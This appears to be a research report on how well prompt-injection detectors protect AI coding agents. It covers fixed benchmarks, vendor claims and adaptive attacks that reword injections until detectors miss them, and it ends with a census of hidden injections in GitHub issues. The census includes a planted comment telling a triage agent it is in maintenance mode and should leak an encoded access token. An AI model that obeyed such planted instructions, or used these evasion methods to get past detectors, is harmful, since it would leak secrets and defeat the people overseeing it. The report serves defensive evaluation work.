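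Suppose an outside detector also stops 70% of attacks. Per 1,000 attacks, it would prevent about 410 compromises of an agent as vulnerable as Claude Code was in Fu and colleagues' study, but only about four of an agent as resistant as Opus 5 was against Shade. The detector would raise the same number of false alarms for both agents. If, as assumed earlier, one item in 10,000 is an attack and the false-positive rate is 1%, there would be about 240 false alarms for each compromise prevented with the first agent and about 25,000 with the second.

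A company that runs small or older models therefore has much more to gain from a detector than one that runs only the most resistant models. But the remaining risk isn't negligible, even when few attempts succeed. With probes in place, Shade still broke four of the 40 scenarios against Opus 5, and one stolen publishing credential could affect every user of a package. Attacks outside the test set may also succeed far more often. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes one such attack, the malicious archive that Johann Rehberger says succeeded 80% of the time.

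The attacks that remain may also be harder to detect, because attacks that work on many models may also fool detectors built on language models. Dziemian and colleagues took the 44 attacks in the competition's replay set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models, where between 44% and 81% worked. Attacks that had beaten only weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones.

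## How detection products score on fixed tests

The 70% detection rate above came from Anthropic's own probes. Most public evidence about third-party products comes from a simpler test, in which the tester runs a fixed set of attacks and harmless texts through the detector and counts the mistakes. No agent acts on the text, and the attacks don't change in response to the detector. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, but the tester's choices can determine which product scores highest.

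### Where to set the threshold

Most detectors give each text a score, usually between 0 and 1, and flag it if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but flags more harmless text. Recall therefore means little without the false-positive rate, since a detector that flagged everything would have a recall of 100%.

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared 15 downloadable detectors at the same false-positive rate. Much of the test text came from two simulations of agents at work. AgentDojo simulates an assistant that handles email, travel, banking and Slack messages, and τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task on untampered data and recorded the results as harmless examples. Liu then planted attacks, ran the same calls again and counted every result that changed as an injection. The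 test also used BIPIA, a benchmark with injections in emails, tables and Stack Overflow answers.

At its default threshold, a detector called PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless AgentDojo results, including the message "Password updated." If every flag had stopped the agent, about 60% of the tasks would have failed with no attacker present. Liu then raised the threshold until PIGuard flagged only 1% of harmless results, at which point it caught 2.1% of the attacks. On BIPIA, at the same false-positive rate, it caught 95.1%.

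The table gives results for five of the detectors. The last three columns show recall at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Detector | False positives on AgentDojo, default threshold | Recall on AgentDojo | Recall on τ-bench | Recall on BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
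| Prismor-1.5B | 6.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

A buyer who relied on BIPIA would choose PIGuard, which was nearly useless on AgentDojo. Across all the detectors, Liu found almost no relation between the rankings on those two benchmarks (a Kendall correlation of 0.01, where 1 means the same order). Even between the two agent benchmarks, the correlation was only 0.28. False-positive rates were more consistent, at 0.67, so measuring a detector's false alarms on one agent's tool results gives a company some indication of how often it will raise them on another's.

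Liu chose each threshold on the same harmless texts used for scoring, which slightly favours the detectors. A customer has to set a threshold in advance and usually uses the same one for everything. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, criticise published evaluations that tune the threshold separately for each dataset or don't disclose it. They tested their own detector with one fixed threshold across 16 benchmarks and capped the overall false-positive rate at 1%. They say users start to ignore or bypass a detector when false alarms rise much above that.

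### Overlap with training data

PIGuard did well on BIPIA because its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. The main test used attack wordings from the half of BIPIA reserved for testing, but PIGuard had been trained on texts of the same form.

Liu's results suggest that the form of the training text matters more than the particular attacks in it. PIGuard's training data also contained 53 of the 62 attack instructions that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short standalone prompts. Inside tool results, PIGuard detected 52.1% of the instructions that were in its training data and 55.8% of those that weren't. The Horizon-Labs detector led on both agent benchmarks. Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in its training data, but the data did include text laid out like an agent's input. Liu searched only for exact copies, so the search may have missed some overlap.

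Giving the detector the user's request didn't solve the problem either. Liu gave two general-purpose models the request with each tool result and asked whether the result contained an attempt to make the assistant do something else. At a 1% false-positive rate, they caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks on the agent benchmarks, fewer than the best dedicated detectors. Both were small models from 2024, and a current one might do better.

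Overlap between training and test data can also inflate a vendor's headline result. In *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) report that their company's detector caught 99.9% of 4,417 Russian-language injections, but they also disclose that at least 27.1% of that test set overlaps the training data.

A detector may score higher on a test it has never seen if a related model wrote part of the test. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, used a Mistral model to write some of the harmful requests in their benchmark. Another small Mistral model at first scored highest at spotting harmful requests, at about 97%. After the researchers had a different model paraphrase the synthetic examples, the small model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. They think the small model had been responding to the related model's writing style.

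### The mix of examples

An overall score is an average, so it depends on which tests the tester includes. HiveTraceGuard-Pro ranked third of 35 detectors on 19 groups of tests, but its maker supplied three of them. It ranked fifth on the 16 public groups. Seven of the 19 groups contain no harmless text, so a detector that flags too much loses no points on them.

The proportion of attacks in a test set also affects the score. Many papers report an F1 score, which combines recall and precision. Goehausen and Sousa calculate that a detector that flagged every item in their collection would have an F1 of 84%, which implies that about 73% of the items were attacks. A coding agent's real input is almost entirely harmless, so the same detector would have an F1 close to zero on it.

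The choice of harmless examples matters as much as their number. A product is more likely to wrongly flag a security report that quotes an attack than a shopping question. Two testers using different examples can therefore accurately measure very different false-positive rates for the same product.

### Four commercial products on 1,018 items

*A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares four commercial products: AWS Bedrock Guardrails, Azure Content Safety, Lakera Guard and DKnownAI Guard. The researchers work at Beijing Caizhi Tech, and their paper promotes DKnownAI Guard.

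The researchers randomly drew 1,018 items labeled malicious or harmful from eight public datasets. They reviewed each one by hand and decided that 166 posed no real threat, which left 852 attacks.

| Product | Attacks flagged (recall) | Harmless items flagged (false-positive rate) |
|---|---|---|
| DKnownAI Guard | 822 of 852 (96.5%) | 16 of 166 (9.6%) |
| Lakera Guard | 812 of 852 (95.3%) | 21 of 166 (12.7%) |
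| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 743 of 852 (87.2%) | 17 of 166 (10.2%) |
| Azure Content Safety | 715 of 852 (83.9%) | 24 of 166 (14.5%) |

Some of DKnownAI Guard's leads are small. It raised one fewer false alarm than the AWS product and caught ten more attacks than Lakera Guard. The researchers' own relabelling could account for differences that small. Their company's view of what counts as a threat presumably shaped both the labels and the product, and they don't describe any outside check on the labels.

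The thresholds also differed. The researchers counted an Azure result as a block if it reported any harmful content above the lowest severity, but counted a Lakera result only if it fell in the top two confidence levels. A different threshold for either product would have changed both of its figures.

The test datasets also include hate speech, pornography and requests for dangerous information, and a product got credit for a block no matter which of its filters triggered it. The recall figures therefore don't measure how many prompt injections each product caught, which is what a company protecting a coding agent mostly needs to know.

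The false-positive rates of around 10% probably overstate the problem for ordinary text. All 166 harmless items came from collections of attacks, so they tend to look suspicious. Li and colleagues make this point and attribute some products' low scores to the data rather than the products, but in their conclusion they describe Azure's low score as a deficiency.

### False alarms, speed and cost in BELLS-O

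BELLS-O is a more independent comparison, because none of its three authors works for a company that sells such products and the UK AI Security Institute funded the work. It covers 33 systems from 17 developers. Some are specialised detectors, and others are general-purpose models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, instructed to judge text. The researchers measured speed and cost as well as accuracy.

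On two public sets of prompt injections, Lakera Guard caught the most attacks (95.6%) but also flagged 14.4% of the harmless prompts. PIGuard caught 92.1% of the attacks and flagged only 0.3% of the harmless prompts. No general-purpose model caught more than 69.2% of the attacks, but the researchers had asked those models to look for harmful requests, not injections, so a better instruction might narrow the gap.

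BELLS-O measured 0.3% for PIGuard, but Liu measured 29.5%. The difference probably comes from the kind of text each used. BELLS-O used prompts, while Liu used the lists, records and confirmation messages that tools return, which are closer to a coding agent's input.

The results change again for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to talk a model into giving harmful answers it would normally refuse.

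| System | Jailbreaks flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.4% | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.7% | 14.4% |

Lakera Guard's 81.9% false-positive rate depends on how Waibl and colleagues labeled their test prompts. They wrapped harmless requests in the same role-play and encoding tricks that attackers use, and counted any flag on them as a false positive. A security team might well want to know that someone is using a jailbreak template, even if the request inside it is harmless. This test and the one by Li and colleagues give Lakera Guard three false-positive rates, 12.7%, 14.4% and 81.9%, none of which was measured on developers' ordinary work.

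Every system had trouble with attacks written in ASCII art, in which keyboard characters form the shapes of letters. The median system caught 11.6% of them, and the two that did well also flagged most of the harmless examples.

Speed matters for an agent because a product may check its text at every step. Lakera Guard and PIGuard each took about 0.21 seconds per prompt. At that speed, a hook that checks before and after each of 50 tool calls would add about 21 seconds to a session. Only one general-purpose model took less than half a second, so the rest would add at least 50 seconds. For jailbreak detection, the leading closed models also cost ten to a hundred times as much as specialised detectors, or more. PIGuard cost about two cents per 1,000 prompts, and the researchers used Lakera's free tier.

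Waibl and colleagues state that their benchmark doesn't cover agents, real traffic or attacks spread over several turns. It is most useful for comparing filters on a chatbot's prompts, and it can at least rule out products that are too slow or raise too many false alarms even on those prompts.

### Harmless text with suspicious words

Some detectors react to words instead of meaning. NotInject tests for this weakness with harmless prompts that contain words common in injections, such as "ignore". It includes no attacks, so it measures only false alarms. It comes from the same researchers as PIGuard, the detector that flagged a routine password message. A detector can evidently learn to tolerate suspicious words in prompts and still wrongly flag unfamiliar kinds of text.

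In CrowdStrike's March release notes, Lapine (2026, *model updates*) reports fewer false positives on harmless prompts with words like "ignore", but gives no rates from before or after the change.

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) studied why this happens in models that screen for harmful content. They fed prompts to several such models one word at a time. The phrase "credit card details" had the most influence on the verdict, and moving it within the prompt could reverse the decision. They blame the training method, because a model that learns only to output "safe" or "unsafe" can do well by memorising a few telling phrases, and nothing in its training makes it account for the rest of the text. Injection detectors often learn in much the same way.

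Software projects are full of such phrases. A developer may use a comment to tell a code checker to ignore the next line, and a configuration file may override a system default. READMEs contain instructions, often including commands to run before anything else. Security discussions are a bigger problem because they quote real attacks, as Nakibly and Babo found when they searched GitHub.

In Liu's data, ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of business emails, but 3.8% of a collection that contained web pages, emails and READMEs in about equal numbers. This gives a rough estimate of 10% for READMEs. Liu left two other detectors out of the comparison because they flagged every README passage. Some detectors did better, with Horizon-Labs flagging 1.1% of the whole collection and the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 flagging 0.1%.

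No test of these products on real coding-agent traffic appears to be public. Liu's READMEs and the coding questions in BIPIA come closest, but neither includes test output, build logs or long source files, and the simulated agents in that study did office work and customer service. A company could collect some of this data by running a detector in report-only mode on its own developers' sessions. Since attacks are rare, nearly every alarm in an ordinary week would be false. To measure recall, the company would also have to plant attacks in its own files and tool results.

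### What vendors disclose about their own figures

CrowdStrike has advertised one of the best-known figures, 99% "detection efficacy of prompt attacks". In about September 2026, the product page for Falcon Guardian, now the company's main AIDR product, listed that figure and a delay of 100 milliseconds or less. A footnote attributed both numbers to internal benchmark testing. On that page, CrowdStrike didn't describe the attacks, give the threshold or false-positive rate, or explain whether "efficacy" meant recall or some other measure. AppSec Santa's *CrowdStrike Falcon AIDR*, a third-party product listing, repeats an earlier version of the claim, with the same 99% but a delay under 30 milliseconds. By December, CrowdStrike's page no longer included the 99% figure.

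Without the false-positive rate and some description of the test set, a customer can't tell whether the 99% figure reflects a good detector, an easy test or a low threshold. The figure may still be accurate, as HiveTraceGuard-Pro's 99.9% is for the test that produced it.

### Independent testing programmes

In March 2026, the testing company NSS Labs (2026) announced a programme for AI protection systems, its term for guardrails and AI firewalls that operate outside the model. It said standardised testing had not yet independently validated these products.

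The test method NSS Labs published on 28 April covers eight areas, including prompt injection, data theft, the security of agents' tool calls, and speed. Vendors don't see all the test cases in advance, which makes it harder to tune a product for the test. NSS Labs doesn't plan to name a winner. It will test each product only on the features its vendor documents, so buyers will have to check whether two products were put through the same tests before comparing their scores.

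No product results from the programme appear to have come out by early December. Some vendors have been close to the project, which will matter when interpreting the results. NSS Labs developed two white papers on the subject with Amazon Web Services, F5 and Microsoft, all of which sell guardrails. One of the papers is a guide to questions that buyers should ask.

A second laboratory, SecureIQLab, announced a similar programme two days after NSS Labs did. *Up to 20 AI Firewall Vendors Face First Independent Security Validation* (2026) describes 32 scenarios. Eight check for false alarms, including on quoted malicious text, and results from these would be useful evidence for developers. SecureIQLab also marks products down if they block an attack without logging it, because the security team then can't investigate. It planned to release results at a conference in August. The Anti-Malware Testing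 Standards Organization (AMTSO), which sets rules for such tests, lists a publication date of 20 July in *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026). Scores for named products don't seem to be public yet.

SecureIQLab's *Cloud WAAP Solutions Near Ceiling on Legacy Attacks* reports results for a different group of products, the firewalls that protect websites. Nine of the 12 firewalls blocked every prompt injection, and the lowest score was 35%. The test can therefore identify a bad product but can't rank the nine that scored 100%. False alarms varied more. On 1,452 harmless web requests, four firewalls raised none and one raised 275, or 18.9%. Only 35 further harmless cases involved language models, so even a firewall that passed all of them could still wrongly flag about 8% of such text.

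### Detection as one layer among several

Few vendors now claim that a text detector is enough on its own. The best argument vendors make for detectors is that they catch attacks other defences miss, and that several imperfect checks together are much harder to get past than any one of them.

F5 sells web firewalls and a guardrail product. In a SecureIQLab test, its firewall alone blocked 19% of attacks on language models. F5 reports that adding the guardrails blocked 97% of all the attacks and 95% of the prompt injections, which means the guardrails stopped about 96% of what the firewall had let through. But the firewall was a much weaker baseline than a recent coding model, because it was designed to stop attacks on websites.

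CrowdStrike argues more broadly for combining hooks inside the agent, inspection of network traffic, and a sensor in the operating system. Its software links records from all three to show what someone asked an agent to do and what then happened on the machine. The hooks now support Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and OpenCode as well as Claude Code.

This argument is good to the extent that the layers examine different evidence. In the example attack, an attacker who rewords the hidden comment to get past one check still has to get the command and the outgoing connection past others. Suppose two checks each catch 70% of attacks. If their failures are unrelated, 9% of attacks get past both, but if they fail on the same attacks, 30% do. Two detectors that read the same text and were trained on similar data are likely to be closer to the second case.

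Adding layers also adds false alarms. If either of two checks can block an action and each wrongly flags 1% of harmless items, together they flag up to 2%. The rate can be much higher with a poorly matched detector. In Liu's tests, PIGuard and Horizon-Labs would make up for each other's weaknesses if run together, but at PIGuard's default threshold the pair would flag at least 29.5% of harmless AgentDojo results.

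A company can limit this problem by having the less precise layers send alerts without blocking anything, since alerts can still be useful. NSS Labs' white papers recommend combining detection with verification for actions where a mistake would be serious. For a coding agent, that could mean requiring a person to approve a package release even if no detector has raised an alert.

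## Tests in which the attacker adapts to the detector

A real attacker whose text gets flagged can reword it and try again. Fixed tests leave this step out, and adaptive tests include it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe the process as a loop:

1. The attacker writes one or more hostile texts.
2. The attacker tries them on the defended system and scores the results.
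3. The attacker keeps the most promising ones.
4. The attacker uses what they learned to write the next batch.

Attackers can adapt faster when they have more information about the detector. An attacker who can download the detector can inspect its internals and calculate which words most affect its output. If the detector returns a confidence score, the attacker can tell from a fall from 0.95 to 0.70 that a change helped, even though the text is still flagged. If it returns only a verdict, the attacker has to guess until something passes. An attacker who can't query the detector at all can practise on a substitute, usually a similar detector that is free to download.

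### Automated search against twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Some of these added warnings or markers to the prompt, some retrained the model, and two relied on a test that was meant to stay hidden from the attacker. The other four were separate detectors: Protect AI's detector, Meta's Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's commercial Model Armor. Of the 12, these four are the most similar to the products that companies sell for coding agents.

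They tested the detectors on 80 AgentDojo scenarios in which an agent does office work. One language model wrote the injections and another rated how close each came to succeeding. The first model then received the ratings, along with the detector's verdict and confidence score, and wrote new versions. It had up to 800 tries per scenario. The table gives the results for an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro.

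| Detector | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack | Median tries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard stopped the fixed attack every time, but the adaptive search still found an attack that worked in 71% of scenarios. The detectors made attacks take up to three and a half times as long, but that still meant only a few dozen automated tries. PIGuard and Protect AI also nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. Some of PIGuard's resistance may therefore come from flagging too much, and a customer who raised its threshold to a usable level might lose that protection.

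The agent's own resistance affects these results. With GPT-5 Mini and no detector, the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. Prompt Guard left that figure unchanged, while Model Armor cut it to 56% and PIGuard to 49%. Across the two models, these three detectors prevented between 0% and 35% of the compromises that would otherwise have happened. The earlier 70% estimate from Anthropic's probes isn't strictly comparable, because it was based on single attempts rather than scenarios that an attacker eventually broke. But a buyer who expects a determined attacker should probably assume a figure well below 70%.

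Many of the successful texts looked like routine office administration. One claimed that a new company policy required a small extra step whenever someone moved a meeting. Nasr and colleagues say that detectors can't flag such texts without raising significantly more false alarms.

They also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls but didn't know whether a defence was in place. Each challenge was beaten by at least one participant. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the participants together succeeded in all, the best individual in 75% and the search in 69%.

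The combined figure favors the attackers because it counts a single success among hundreds of people. Individual submissions failed far more often. With Prompt Guard, about 1% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini and 24% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without it, the rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash was 9%. The detector presumably didn't help the attackers, so the difference probably reflects who attempted each challenge and how much they had already learned.

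### Evasion of Microsoft's and Meta's detectors

Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, mainly tested whether altered attacks could get past a detector. Several of them work at Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing. They altered 476 prompt injections in two ways.

The first set of attacks contained 12 character tricks, such as inserting invisible characters or swapping letters for lookalikes. These are not adaptive, because they are the same for every detector. The second set contained eight algorithms that replace or misspell words and use the detector's response to choose the next change. The table shows the share of injections each detector missed, averaged over the methods in each set.

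| Detector | Missed before any change | Missed after character tricks | Missed after adaptive word changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Prompt Shield (Microsoft) | 41% | 72% | 63% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 62% | 77% | 95% |
| Protect AI, version 2 | 16% | 20% | 68% |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 0.2% | 70% | 3% |
| Vijil | 1% | 88% | 15% |

Hackett and colleagues report the last two columns as attack success rates, but these rates apparently include attacks that the detector would have missed without the adaptive changes. Azure Prompt Shield missed 41% of the injections in their original form, so the changes added only about 22 percentage points to the success rate.

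Version 2 of Protect AI's detector, released five months after version 1, was much better at catching both the original attacks and the character tricks. The adaptive method still raised version 2's miss rate from 16% to 68%. A buyer who tested it only with known tricks would have thought it far more robust than it was.

Meta's detector, by contrast, was vulnerable to character tricks but missed few of the reworded attacks. The test included no harmless text, so it could not measure false positives.

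Azure Prompt Shield returns a verdict without a confidence score, so Hackett and colleagues used version 2 of Protect AI's detector, which is free to download, to work out which words in their attacks mattered most. They then changed those words before sending the attacks to Azure. This modestly raised the average success rate, from about 64% to 70%.

Some of the altered texts may no longer work as attacks, because a synonym can change the instruction in an injection. Hackett and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure this effect rigorously. Nasr and colleagues avoided the problem by counting a success only when the agent carried out the attacker's task. The Azure results are also old. Hackett and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the vendors between February 2024 and April 2025, and Microsoft may have fixed some of them since.

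### Tests from 2026

No full repeat of either experiment on the current commercial detectors seems to be public. Several newer studies test parts of the same question.

*Prompt Overflow* (2026) targets detectors including Prompt Guard 2 and version 2 of Protect AI's detector. It exploits the fact that a detector inspects only part of a long text, while the model reads all of it. This could matter a great deal for coding agents, which often read long files and logs.

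*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (October 2026) describes a simple attack that works on several detectors. The paper's proposed fix almost eliminates the known form of the attack but doesn't stop attackers who adapt to it. Protect AI's update had much the same result.

*CodeSentinel* (2026) is more encouraging and more relevant, because it presents a detector designed for injections in code. The detector's developers tried three adaptive attacks, each aimed at a different part of it. One attack used decoys to draw attention away from the real injection, and reduced the detector's score from 0.82 to 0.74. The loss is small, but the developers chose the attacks themselves, and most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well in their developers' tests.

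Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, ran much longer attacks on a chatbot that held three secrets. The attacker wrote ten prompts per round and learned from the answers. One defence checked incoming prompts against fixed patterns and then with a language model. It leaked severely in round 39, after about 380 prompts had achieved little. The other single defences that relied on the model failed between rounds 49 and 277.

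Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, conclude that only a fixed filter on the chatbot's answers withstood the attacks. It allowed no leaks in 15,000 attempts. But the filter blocked answers that contained text from the system prompt, and leaks were counted using almost the same criterion. An answer that encoded the secret could have passed the filter without being counted as a leak, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems.

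Another result from the same study supports using layers of defence. When the researchers combined all the defences except the answer filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks extracted fragments of the instructions, but none extracted a secret. Nasr and colleagues had found that their attacks still worked against several detectors stacked together. The newer study used more varied layers, which may explain the difference, but its attacker may also have been weaker.

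Controls on actions may be harder to evade than detectors that judge text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, which checks each tool call against fixed rules. Progent cut the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack tailored to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. The test used only one adaptive template and one small model, so a stronger attacker might succeed more often.

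The agents' models have probably changed more than the detectors have. Schneier (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that preventing injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

### The claim that most defences stop less than half of attacks

*Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, a taxonomy by Narek Maloyan and Dmitry Namiot, reports in its abstract that most of the 18 defences it analysed achieve less than 50% mitigation against sophisticated adaptive attacks.

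Maloyan and Namiot don't show how they arrived at this figure. They ran no experiments to replicate the results they cite, and they don't define "mitigation" or list a value for each of the 18 defences. In their introduction, they mention 12 defences, not 18.

The review's closest support for its claim that most of 18 defences achieve less than 50% mitigation is a table of six detectors, which adaptive attacks bypass between 78% and 93% of the time. All six would fall below 50%, but they are only a third of the 18. The review credits the figures to Nasr and colleagues, whose paper gives different ones: 71% rather than 89% for PIGuard, and 90% rather than 78% for Model Armor. Nasr and colleagues didn't test two of the six detectors, TaskTracker and Instruction Detection.

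The original experiments still support the conclusion that adaptive attacks defeat most published detectors. The 50% figure adds no further evidence, and a buyer shouldn't use it to estimate how many attacks a product will stop.

### What feedback a real attacker gets

Nasr and colleagues gave their attacker the detector's confidence score after every try. Whether a real attacker could get those scores depends on how the vendor distributes the product.

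An attacker can realistically adapt to open detectors such as Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Protect AI's, because anyone can download them and run as many tests as they like without the victim noticing. The same applies to a commercial product that runs on the developer's machine, if the attacker can get a copy. Cisco's DefenseClaw, for instance, does its matching locally by default.

Cloud services usually reveal less. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) note in *CorrectGuard* that commercial detectors often return only a decision. An attacker can still open an account with a service such as Azure's and query it. Hackett and colleagues did this, but they assumed that no rate limit would stop them. Lakera Guard has had a free tier.

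A product such as CrowdStrike's is harder to practise on, because CrowdStrike sells it to companies. An attacker would need to pose as a customer, steal a customer's credentials or work for a customer. Even then, they might not know which product the victim uses or how the victim has configured it. Attackers are more likely to practise on a substitute detector, and the small gain in the Azure experiment suggests that this works only moderately well.

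The victim's own system gives the attacker very little feedback. In the example attack, the person who planted the hidden comment in issue 123 learns only whether the token arrives. If it doesn't, the detector may have flagged the comment, the model may have refused, the machine may have blocked the connection, or the developer may never have asked an agent to read the issue. An attacker can learn more from agents that reply to issues in public.

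But the attacker can rehearse most of the attack in private. *IterInject* (2026) describes an automated attacker that practises on the real Claude Code harness with a model from MiniMax. After each try, a program checks the agent's reply and the files on the machine, then reports whether the injection succeeded, partly succeeded, was detected or had no effect. An attacker could add a downloadable detector to this setup and would then lack only the victim's exact product and settings.

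### Whether probing would expose the attacker

An attacker who has to experiment on the live system risks discovery. In the tests by Deep and colleagues, every defence that failed did so abruptly, after a long period in which the attacker achieved almost nothing. Hundreds of odd prompts from one source should attract attention, unless the security team already has more false alarms than it can review.

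This protection is weaker if the attacker needs fewer tries. Against the four detectors in the Gemini 2.5 Pro table, the median successful search took between 21 and 46 tries. *ALIBI* (2026) reports similar numbers for a related task, in which an attacker writes misleading code comments to fool language models that look for security flaws. About ten queries were enough to fool each of the paper's four systems in more than half of cases, and 30 queries raised this to around 90%.

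Many attackers won't adapt their attacks to the detector. The hidden attacks that Nakibly and Babo collected from GitHub mostly failed against current models, even without a detector. Nasr and colleagues say that detectors are useful against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. For a company that mainly faces such attacks, a good fixed test may predict a detector's performance better than an adaptive one. But for an attacker, a company whose packages run on millions of machines is worth a few hours of automated searching for an attack that the detector misses.

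### From chatbots and office assistants to coding agents

None of these experiments put a commercial detector in front of a coding agent and let the attacker adapt to both. Hackett and colleagues used standalone prompts, and Deep and colleagues attacked a chatbot through its conversation. The AgentDojo tests are closer, because the hostile text arrived in tool results and the attack worked only if the agent acted on it.

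The detectors' weaknesses probably carry over to coding agents, because an attacker can reword a README as easily as a calendar entry. A detector for coding agents also has to allow the many legitimate instructions in software projects, which leaves the attacker more wording to choose from.

The high rates of compromise carry over less well, because they also depend on the model and the setting. VentureBeat reports that an attacker with 200 attempts never succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through a graphical interface, the attacker's chance of at least one success reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Coding agents are still not immune, since some attacks on newer models succeeded in Anthropic's later coding tests.

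To compromise a coding agent, the attacker needs a text that gets past the detector and that the model follows. So many texts worked on the models from 2025 that an attacker's search could usually find one that did both. Far fewer work on a model as resistant as Opus 5, and nobody has published a test of how many of those a good detector would catch. With hooks, the command the model writes must also look harmless. The attacker controls that command only indirectly, but an instruction to run a script already in the project would keep it short and ordinary.

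## How often injections appear in the wild

In all these experiments, the attacks came from researchers, their software or contest participants, so the results don't show how often a working agent meets an attack. That rate heavily affects what share of a detector's alarms are false. The best evidence on it so far is a November 2026 census of GitHub by Nakibly and Babo. The last row of the earlier table on false alarms uses the attack rate from that census.

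### How the census worked

Nakibly and Babo collected every public issue and pull request created on GitHub from June to September 2026, about 95.1 million in total. They added roughly 47.6 million issues, pull requests, reviews and comments, most of them older, from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity that now has large gaps. They then narrowed down these 142.7 million items in four steps:

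1. A program looked for text that GitHub doesn't display but an agent receives. In issues, pull requests and comments, this meant HTML comments. After the program discarded routine markers from GitHub apps, 4.9 million items (3.4%) still had hidden text.
2. Two language models read the hidden text. A small, fast model flagged anything doubtful, and a stronger one re-examined those items. They kept 13,141.
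3. The researchers removed text from the projects' own templates. Many projects provide a form for new issues, with guidance in HTML comments. GitHub copies the form into each issue, so the guidance looks as if the issue's author had hidden it. This step removed 60% of what the models had kept.
4. The researchers reviewed the remaining 5,251 items by hand, checking the full text, the repository and sometimes its code.

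They ended up with 2,281 findings, about 16 per million items. Few of these were attacks.

| Purpose of the hidden text | Findings | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directing the project's own agents | 1,519 (67%) | An agent claims a task so that other agents leave it alone |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 (16%) | A request for the AI reviewer to write in Japanese |
| Restricting or exposing agents | 345 (15%) | An instruction not to edit the section meant for humans |
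| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 (2%) | An instruction to send the agent's credentials to an outside server |

### The 43 attacks

The 43 attacks amount to about one in 3.3 million items. Including the incomplete archive doesn't change the rate much. The complete four-month collection contained 32 attacks, or one in 3 million items, and the archive contained 11, or one in 4.3 million.

More than half of the attacks (24) targeted an agent that the project itself runs. Seventeen targeted triage agents, which sort and label new issues; five targeted agents in automated build and test systems; and two targeted code review agents. Nine attacks named the target agent's real tools or output fields, so the attackers had evidently read the project's workflow files.

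One of the most elaborate attacks targeted the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. In July 2026, someone opened an issue that looked like an ordinary startup crash report. A hidden comment addressed the agent that checks for duplicate issues and told it it was in a maintenance mode. The comment then instructed the agent to use its shell tool to copy an access token, in encoded form, to a place where later steps of the workflow might reveal it. The encoding would have prevented GitHub from automatically masking the token in logs.

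Nineteen of the 43 attacks tried to steal secrets like this token. Eight tried to forge an agent's verdict, for example by telling a triage agent that someone had already approved the issue. The other 16 tried to make the agent do an unrelated task. Eleven of those were copies of the same bait issue, which one account posted in its own repositories to make visiting agents star and follow its projects.

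Excluding that account, only eight of the attacks were aimed at any coding agent that happened to read them. These most closely match the example of a developer who asks a terminal agent to fix issue 123. Such a developer is very unlikely to encounter a hidden attack in a randomly chosen public issue. Attacks were similarly rare in READMEs. Nakibly and Babo found two distinct attacks, each with one copy, in the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories, and none in 250,000 READMEs from new repositories.

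The risk is much higher for a prominent project. Gemini CLI's repository received four of the attacks between March and August. GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in a single sequence, and the first and last attacks are about 7,300 numbers apart, so hidden attacks made up very roughly one in 2,000 items. That is more than a thousand times the GitHub average, though it overstates the rate somewhat because the period begins and ends with an attack. Even at that rate, a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would raise about 20 false alarms for each attack it caught.

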